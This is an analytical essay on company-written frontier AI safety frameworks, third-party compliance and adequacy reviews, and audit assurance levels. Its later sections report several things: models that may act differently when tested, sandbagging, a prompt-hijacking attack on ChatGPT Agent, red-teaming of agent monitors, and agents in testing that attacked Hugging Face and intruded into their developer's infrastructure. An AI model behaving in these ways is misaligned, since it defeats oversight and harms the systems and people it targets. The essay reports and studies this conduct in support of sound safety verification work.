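# From company-written safety frameworks to third-party specifications for verifying frontier AI

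## Who writes the safety rules for frontier AI now

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has published a safety framework, a document in which the company states which severe risks it tracks and what it will do when its models reach given levels of capability. These risks include help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developer's control. The company writes the framework, judges whether it has complied, and can revise it.

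METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish a framework, and four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Companies still write their own frameworks, but publishing one is no longer purely voluntary. A California law now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the European Union has a code of practice on what one should cover.

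### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks work as a chain of if-then rules. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added protection. It runs evaluations, or tests of what the model can do, to see whether the model is near that threshold. If it is, the developer adds safeguards to the product to keep users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and tightens security around the model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without restrictions. Many frameworks also give conditions for halting work if the safeguards are not ready. The rest of the framework covers governance, including who signs off on decisions, who oversees those people, and how the company will update the text.

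All twelve companies in METR's comparison have deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a provision for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Fewer companies make the more demanding commitments. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a deployment, eight give conditions for stopping development, and only seven commit to testing that does not understate what a model can do. METR counted whether each clause exists, which gives little indication of how strong it is. METR also used a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic replaced two months later.

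In the 2025 edition, for example, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. METR reports that Anthropic assessed how close Claude 3.7 Sonnet was to the threshold by running trials of how much it helped novices, measuring how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public set of biology questions. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model past the threshold only after putting a package of protections called ASL-3 in place and running a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger.

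Anthropic's public log of the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) includes the 2024 plan for that package. The plan had four layers of product safeguards: access controls fitted to the type of user, classifiers (AI models that screen questions and answers as they pass), slower monitoring of traffic afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards). The security measures ranged from hardware keys for staff who handle model weights to decoy weights meant to expose intruders. Anthropic has since put ASL-3 protections into effect and now promises to keep them at least as strong. But the whole chain depends on the word "significantly", which has no numerical threshold and which Anthropic itself interprets.

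### Three frameworks side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is currently at version 3.4, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The table's information on Google DeepMind is based on METR's comparison, and its description of OpenAI's decision-making chain is based on The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

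| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | 2, dated 15 April 2025 | 3.0, in METR's comparison of December 2025 |
| Risk levels | Four thresholds: known-type chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment |
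| What triggers a test | A risk report every three to six months, plus extra analysis for a markedly more capable or riskier model | A planned deployment; the Critical level also applies during development | A timetable for evaluations; across the frameworks this typically means during training, before deployment and after it |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must also approve | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | Google DeepMind, which defines the levels; METR also records provisions for oversight |

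One company's capability levels do not correspond to another's. OpenAI calls a capability High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. Google DeepMind traces the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and sets the level at the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Anthropic used to attach a fixed list of controls to each threshold. It now recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, but does not specify what the argument should consist of.

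The three companies also track different dangers, so a model could cross a threshold at one company that has no equivalent at another. Google DeepMind has a category for harmful manipulation. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its 2025 revision, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported, because it decided to track only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Anthropic's table of thresholds includes neither manipulation nor cyberattacks, though the other two companies track cyberattacks.

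Anthropic has also changed what triggers a test. Its 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The schedule is now mostly calendar-based. Extra analyses depend on whether Anthropic itself finds a model significantly more capable, or significantly riskier, than those it has already written about.

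Two decisions in 2026 show who has the power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. In August, after running preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had yet to release, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that threshold itself, and a model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also chose how to respond. It introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It said that it would also ask government agencies and independent groups to test the model before deployment.

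Anthropic's case, in November, concerned its threshold for automated research. The company counts this threshold as met if, among other things, it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged not to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy makes outside review of a risk report compulsory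 in two cases: when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, requests it, and when the report omits important information from its public version and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is over this threshold.

### What the author can change

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a commitment not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its safety framework, a complete rewrite that dropped this unconditional pledge. The company now keeps two lists, one of measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do, and one of more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry but declines to commit to on its own.

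Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also hoped that frameworks like its own would become industry standards or shape legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company as writing that some of this had "played out as we hoped" and some had not.

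Anthropic replaced the pledge with two conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building a model as capable as its own, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can make one too. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either promise applies.

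In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but argues that it broke promises others had relied on, and that this will make later cooperation between laboratories and governments harder. In a companion post, he reads the new text as a plan of action with few real commitments, one that rests on trust because the company can change the contents at any time. The collective action argument seems sound, since a pause by one company alone may well add little safety. But it applies to any burdensome promise that one company makes alone, so a framework is least dependable where keeping it would hurt the company most. OpenAI allowed for this in 2025 with a clause that, according to The Decoder, lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model.

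Smaller edits can matter too. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests. That may be right, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting the lapse, but the company that missed the deadline was also the one that changed it. A developer also controls who carries out the rules. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language article relaying a Financial Times report, says that in late July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed its gravest risks and divided the work among other teams, while continuing to call the Preparedness Framework the basis of its approach.

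The same freedom lets a company be more cautious than the text requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week delay in training the next one, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He presented both as voluntary, and Anthropic will itself judge when it has met the stricter standard it set.

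### The case for company-written rules

Developers have good arguments for writing the safety rules themselves. They know their systems better than anyone outside, and that knowledge goes out of date fast. In 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one. It revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026, after readers pointed out that doubling the speed of progress is different from doubling the productivity of researchers, and revised it again in July. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." It issued five editions of the policy between February and July 2026, and a slower author would have left the ambiguous wording in force.

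A company can also use its own rules to push itself and its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a race to the top, in which recruits choose a company for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in it. Frameworks spread from one company to twelve in a little over two years, which fits that account, though the Seoul commitments must have played a part. Public goals may also help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company, by its own assessment, met a target for finding jailbreaks almost three months early.

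These arguments support letting developers write some parts of the safety rules more than others. A developer's knowledge of its model is a good reason to let it design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how much risk everyone else should bear, which is hardly a technical question. A company that can revise its rules in a few weeks can also weaken good rules as quickly as it repairs bad ones.

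### Terms for outside checking

Any check of a company or a system needs criteria, meaning written requirements to judge it against. In a safety framework, the company sets its own criteria. A standard is a set of criteria that a recognised body has agreed for common use. A specification states requirements exactly enough for a test to show whether a company meets them. It is a third-party specification if no developer subject to it controls the body that writes and revises it. Anthropic's "strong argument" is a criterion but not a specification, because two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a company had produced one. Anthropic itself notes that one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's."

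An evaluation tests a model or its safeguards, for example by trying to get the model to help with a pathogen. A frontier AI audit is broader. An outsider uses non-public information to verify a developer's claims and practices on safety and security, including whether the company reported evaluation results honestly, guarded the model's weights and followed its own sign-off procedure.

Checks also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party check, a company examines itself, as Anthropic does in its regular internal reviews of how it applies its policy. In a second-party check, a customer inspects a supplier before buying. A third-party check is done by a body independent of both. Anthropic has committed to a third-party review about once a year, which covers whether it followed the main procedures in its policy but not substantive outcomes. The outside reviews of its risk reports go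 further, with reviewers commenting publicly on the quality of Anthropic's reasoning. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. However, Anthropic selects them, with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and wrote the terms of the review, so even an independent reviewer can be working from the company's own criteria.

Anthropic does not defend this arrangement as permanent. It suggests in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate, with standards bodies and auditors doing some of this voluntarily in the meantime. Amodei proposes similar legislation in his November essay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with regulators able to block a release.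 Licensed testers would still need written rules to test against, and developers currently write most of the candidate rules. What would lead people outside the companies to write them instead, and why would a developer that can revise its own rules within weeks accept rules it cannot revise?

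## Auditing a company against its own rules

The simplest outside check is to take a developer's published safety framework as given and assess whether the developer follows it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* and work out how a company could commission one. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, in which the outsider judges whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to manage the risk. They knew of no practical guidance on running compliance reviews of safety frameworks, so they drew most of their evidence from auditing in other industries.

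### The steps of a compliance review

The company first chooses a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm on their knowledge of AI, their experience with risk management and compliance reviews, their reputation, and their ability to keep secrets. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) rate high on everything except knowledge of frontier AI, where they rate low. Organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper was written. They therefore favour pairing the two, usually with the accounting firm in charge and the testing organisation as its subcontractor. This costs more to set up and can make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

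The company and the reviewer then settle what the reviewer may see. The paper sorts the possible sources into four layers:

- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company means to govern itself.
- Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational sources include staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a piece of work from start to finish.
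- Technical sources include evaluation results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests.

Each further layer of access makes the findings more reliable but exposes more of the company's secrets. A reviewer can confirm from organisation charts that a company has an officer in charge of its framework, but not whether that officer has ever refused anything.

Next the reviewer needs a way to grade the promises. The easiest is to grade each one as the company wrote it, for example as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant. A more exact method is a control framework, which turns each promise into an objective and each objective into controls, the procedures or technical measures that a reviewer can look for. In the paper's example, the objective is that a model's safety case (the written argument that it is safe enough) stays accurate after release. Five yes-or-no controls support it, including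 two named staff who monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of the ways the model could cause harm. The reviewer tests a random set of controls and notes any deviations. A third method is to grade each process on a five-step maturity scale, but the authors think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

Under the control framework, the company or a firm it hires writes the controls before the review begins, so the company can end up setting the criteria twice, first in its safety framework and again in the controls.

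After the review, the company decides what to publish and what to do about any breaches. It could publish nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned fixes. It could carry on regardless of the findings, or delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas or in all areas. If it requires compliance only in key areas, the company may act only on the findings it agrees with.

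Reviews can happen whenever the company chooses, at fixed intervals, or after a trigger such as a planned release. A company that chooses the timing can wait until it expects to look good, and staff who know the date may behave better around it. Tying the review to a release brings scrutiny when the risk is highest, but it may delay the release, so companies are likely to resist it.

### From the least to the most demanding design

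Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three designs.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluator | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Information | Structural sources | Structural and procedural sources, plus staff interviews | All four layers |
| Grading | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
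| Disclosure | A public statement that the review took place | Overall result in public; summary to major customers, industry bodies and governments | Summary in public; detailed results to those same groups |
| After a breach | No delay | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | The same, for a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

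A company can combine elements from different columns, but some combinations work poorly. Controls are hard to test from organisation charts alone, and an evaluator adds little to a reading of board minutes. According to the paper, the first two designs are within reach of leading developers for a first review. The public would learn very little from the minimalist design, because the company would not have to disclose whether it passed. Even under the comprehensive design, a company can go ahead while breaking some of its own rules.

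The paper lists three main expected benefits. Companies would probably keep their promises more often, because people tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and staff sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told senior management. Boards and employees would learn whether the company follows its framework. Governments, customers and rival developers would get independent evidence of this, which would be particularly useful to rivals because Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released.

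An audit takes money and staff time, and it creates new ways for secrets to leak. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case it describes, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may also be too generous. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, or because a record that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could be used against it in court. According to the paper, ordinary audit practice, such as logging what reviewers read and interviewing staff in private, can control most of these problems. That seems plausible, though nobody has yet shown it for frontier AI.

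### Why a pass does not establish safety

In a compliance review, the reviewer checks whether a company followed its own written rules. In an adequacy review, the reviewer checks whether those rules and the company's conduct are enough to address the danger. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards only once a model can design a pandemic pathogen unaided. If its model could coach a graduate student through the same work, the developer would add no safeguards, and an honest compliance reviewer would pass it on every point even though the review had made the public no safer.

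The argument holds for any framework, because a company cannot violate a commitment it never made. Judging developers on compliance alone also creates a bad incentive, since a developer can improve its result by promising less or writing more vaguely. Homewood and colleagues partly concede this point, warning that reviews of vague commitments could turn into "mere box-ticking exercises".

A company's failure to follow its own rules is also weak evidence of danger. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found four shortfalls and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. Compliance alone doesn't ensure safety, but even good rules protect nobody if the company ignores them.

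Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons shows why checking whether a company follows its rules is different from judging whether those rules are adequate. The company revised the threshold in May 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists the revision among the changes since the previous report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A compliance reviewer would apply the current wording and pass the company, while an adequacy reviewer would consider whether Anthropic should have changed the threshold.

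Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about. That may be true, and the wording is somewhat easier to test because it specifies that the model must replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

A company can also keep more than one set of rules. Anthropic handles laws such as California's in compliance documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the legal framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. If Calvin is right, a reviewer who checked only the legal framework could pass a company that was ignoring its stricter voluntary policy.

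Reviewers have no settled source of criteria for an adequacy review. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes assessments in which outsiders check whether a developer's tests measure the real danger and whether its conclusions follow from the results. But it acknowledges that the field has no technical standards for frontier capability evaluations, which makes the results of different assessors hard to compare. For now, a reviewer who goes beyond the company's criteria has to rely largely on personal judgement.

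### One commitment, taken apart

Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections looks fairly concrete. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first screening models of this type. It also promises access controls for trusted users who are exempt from screening, several ways of looking for jailbreaks, and "a number of noteworthy security controls". It adds that "specifics may change", as long as the measures stay equally robust and its Risk Reports include updates. An auditor could split the promise into six assertions.

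| Assertion to test | What records could settle | What the wording leaves undefined | Could the company pass by changing the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers screen the model's traffic | Which traffic they screened, from logs and settings | Which users and products the promise covers | Yes, by exempting more users |
| They are at least as robust as the first version | Results of past tests on both versions | "Robust": no set of attacks, measure or margin | Yes, by choosing another measure |
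| Only trusted users are exempt | Who received an exemption and who approved it | "Trusted" | Yes, by loosening the entry conditions |
| The company keeps looking for jailbreaks | Contracts, bounty payments and internal reports | "Continually": no interval | Only by amending the policy |
| Noteworthy security controls are in place | An inventory of controls | "Noteworthy" and "a number of" | Yes, by swapping one control for another |
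| Risk Reports carry updates | A comparison of internal changes with the published reports | How large a change must be to count | Only by amending the policy |

An auditor could largely rely on records to check the assertions about jailbreak hunting and published updates. The assertion about robustness matters most for safety, but records are not enough to check it until someone decides which attacks count and how to score them. For example, a new classifier might stop more of the old attacks but fewer of the recent ones. The auditor would also need to find the binding text, because Anthropic describes this part of its policy as an overview of commitments it has made elsewhere.

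The question of which users the promise covers has already come up. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. A reviewer could confirm that count from logs, but whether the company broke its promise depends on whether the contractors counted as trusted users with a valid exemption. Two careful reviewers could read the same logs and disagree about that.

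The terms can change with or without an amendment to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose an amendment, the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it must be published by the date it takes effect. This process is a real hurdle, though an internal one. Most of the changes in the table would not need an amendment, because the promise already allows the specifics to change.

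A company that finds it has fallen short of its own rules can change the rules, as Anthropic did for three of the four shortfalls in its 2024 self-review. It lengthened the testing interval it had overrun, clarified whether it could replace the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy, and noted in the new policy that it could not yet confidently predict the sixfold scaling margin that the old one had called for. It reported a change in practice only for the fourth shortfall, tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The change was to track such gaps systematically. Some of the edits to the policy were probably right, since a rule is not useful if nobody knows how to follow it. But the next reviewer would find the company compliant on all three points even if its conduct had stayed the same.

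### The outside reviews so far

According to Homewood and colleagues, two developers had committed by May 2025 to commissioning reviews of their compliance with their frameworks. They were Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI had made a narrower promise to have third parties audit its security controls. As of early December 2026, no result from Anthropic's annual procedural review appears to be public.

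METR wrote the outside reviews that have appeared so far. They cover Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company presents its argument about how dangerous its models are, and they are closer to adequacy reviews. Under the current policy, an external reviewer comments on whether the report has enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. But the reviewer judges an argument about particular models, which is narrower than judging the whole framework.

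For its first review, which covered a pilot report, METR (2025) saw drafts with and without redactions and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review changed during the process. METR found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

The 2026 reviews criticised the reasoning more than the conclusions. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak and worried that the model might behave differently when it could tell it was being tested. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR based some of its confidence on evidence from outside the report, which was that the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

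In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and counted one missing answer as a no. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own evaluations of the model. A compliance reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic published a report with the required headings without finding any of these problems.

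Anthropic's August report received two reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

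More access did not fully settle whether Anthropic had met its own criterion. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra of METR was more definite. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the study and the policy, it looked as if the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. Anthropic declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing five days after METR published, though the timing alone does not show that the review prompted the filing.

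Outsiders have limited means of checking the reviewer's work. In the November study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it described the ones that mattered to its conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right decision. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the October review, but it did not use it and redacted nothing.

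One organisation wrote all of these reviews, and they all concern one developer, though that may be changing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The Next Web found that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not yet used its power to request an outside review.

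### What a weak test can still produce

Defenders of compliance reviews can accept most of these objections and still support the reviews, because a reviewer who cannot tell whether a company kept a promise has found a defect in the promise. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies require reviewers to list every commitment that needs a clearer definition and to report openly when they cannot determine compliance. The list for the promise about ASL-3 protections would include "robust", "trusted" and "noteworthy", and Anthropic would then have to define those words or explain why it would not.

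The reviews also leave a record of what an auditor learned while testing controls, such as which documents existed, which ones staff could not find, and which questions people answered differently. METR's reviews from March and May 2026 give some idea of what a public version could look like. Each time, METR published a review of the report it first received and another of a revised version, with an appendix on the process and the differences between the two, so readers can see which criticisms came before which changes. METR also recommended larger samples and finer answer options for Anthropic's staff surveys, advice that another developer could use without knowing Anthropic's secrets.

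This is a good argument for reviews whose findings reach people outside the company, but a much weaker one for confidential reviews. A developer that receives a private list of its vague promises can make them specific, but it can also delete them, and no outsider except the reviewer would know which defects prompted the change. The confidentiality terms of the first contract would determine whether the reviewer could use that knowledge at the next company.

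## What outside verifiers can see and how sure they can be

An outside tester needs very little access to prove that a safeguard fails, because one successful attack is enough. The tester needs far more access, as well as time and independence, to support the conclusion that a model or a company is safe enough. A tester who can only send questions to a finished product does not know whether the company also runs a version without the safeguards. A tester with three weeks will try fewer attacks than a determined criminal with a year. If the company picks which employees the tester meets, the tester may miss whatever those employees do not know or will not mention, even on a long visit.

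### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for stating how much confidence an audit supports. Several of its authors work for organisations that test models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the limits it describes are limits of their own work.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Time | What the auditor still takes on trust | Example of a conclusion it supports |
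|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off; an organisation chart; written statements from the company | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Months at least | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
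| AAL-3, high | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; any decision the auditor wants to examine | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of hardware and buildings | Continuous | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the people who designed the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even on the assumption that it was trying to cheat |

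At AAL-1 the auditor has black-box access, which means it can send inputs to the model and read the outputs. The company also provides a few extras, such as the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But the auditor could miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a company that documents one procedure and follows another. The findings go out of date quickly, and because they cover a single system, they give little indication of how the company handles models it uses only internally. Some other industries would not call this work an audit.

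An AAL-2 auditor has gray-box access, meaning a partial view of the model's internals, and relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the model it is testing is the one customers use, and looks for sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability. These checks could expose a company that had reported only its most flattering results, but they would probably not reveal a secret training run.

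AAL-3 requires white-box access, meaning the auditor can examine everything inside the model. To fool auditors at this level, a company would have to corrupt their monitoring tools or collude with others. Brundage and colleagues expect that very suspicious parties would still refuse to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, so they propose AAL-4 for those cases. They borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

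In January 2026 the paper placed the best existing work at AAL-1. It recommended that level as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in common methods and in ways to protect their secrets. Its guesses were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both requiring large investments that would have to start soon. Its cost estimates are equally rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These are modest sums for a company that trains frontier models, so secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than cost.

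### Testing by governments and non-profits

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI describes its collaborations with both in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). By September 2025, CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year for abilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. The collaborations also included simulated attacks on the safeguards against biological misuse.

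The most detailed example concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent's instructions, and the full attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. This finding is solid even though CAISI saw only part of OpenAI's operations. If CAISI had found nothing, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the team nearly dismissed the flaws it did find.

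Governments have also tried to solve the secrecy problem with technology. According to Brundage and colleagues, UK AISI and Anthropic have tested secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that let an outsider run an evaluation while protecting both sides' secrets. So far they have tested them only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

Non-profits have a longer record of testing before release. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside tests of GPT-5 in 2025 covered long autonomous tasks, deception and evasion of oversight, planning of laboratory work, and cyberattacks. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. Most of this testing is at or near AAL-1 because it concerns what one model can do.

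In 2026 METR also began to examine how developers control the models they use internally. METR lists a three-week exercise, published in March, in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that agents inside these companies act against their developers' intentions. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, so METR could study systems that the public had never used.

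The public does not always get as much assurance as the evaluator. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test its monitoring of agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, though OpenAI had them accompanied and did not let its devices leave the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they had no right to disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

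### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders study what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of this work in unusual detail.

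OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how far they worked together, and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. It excluded OpenAI's own investigation and plans to prevent a repeat, earlier incidents during training, and a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators did not see OpenAI's separate report before publication and did not check its claims.

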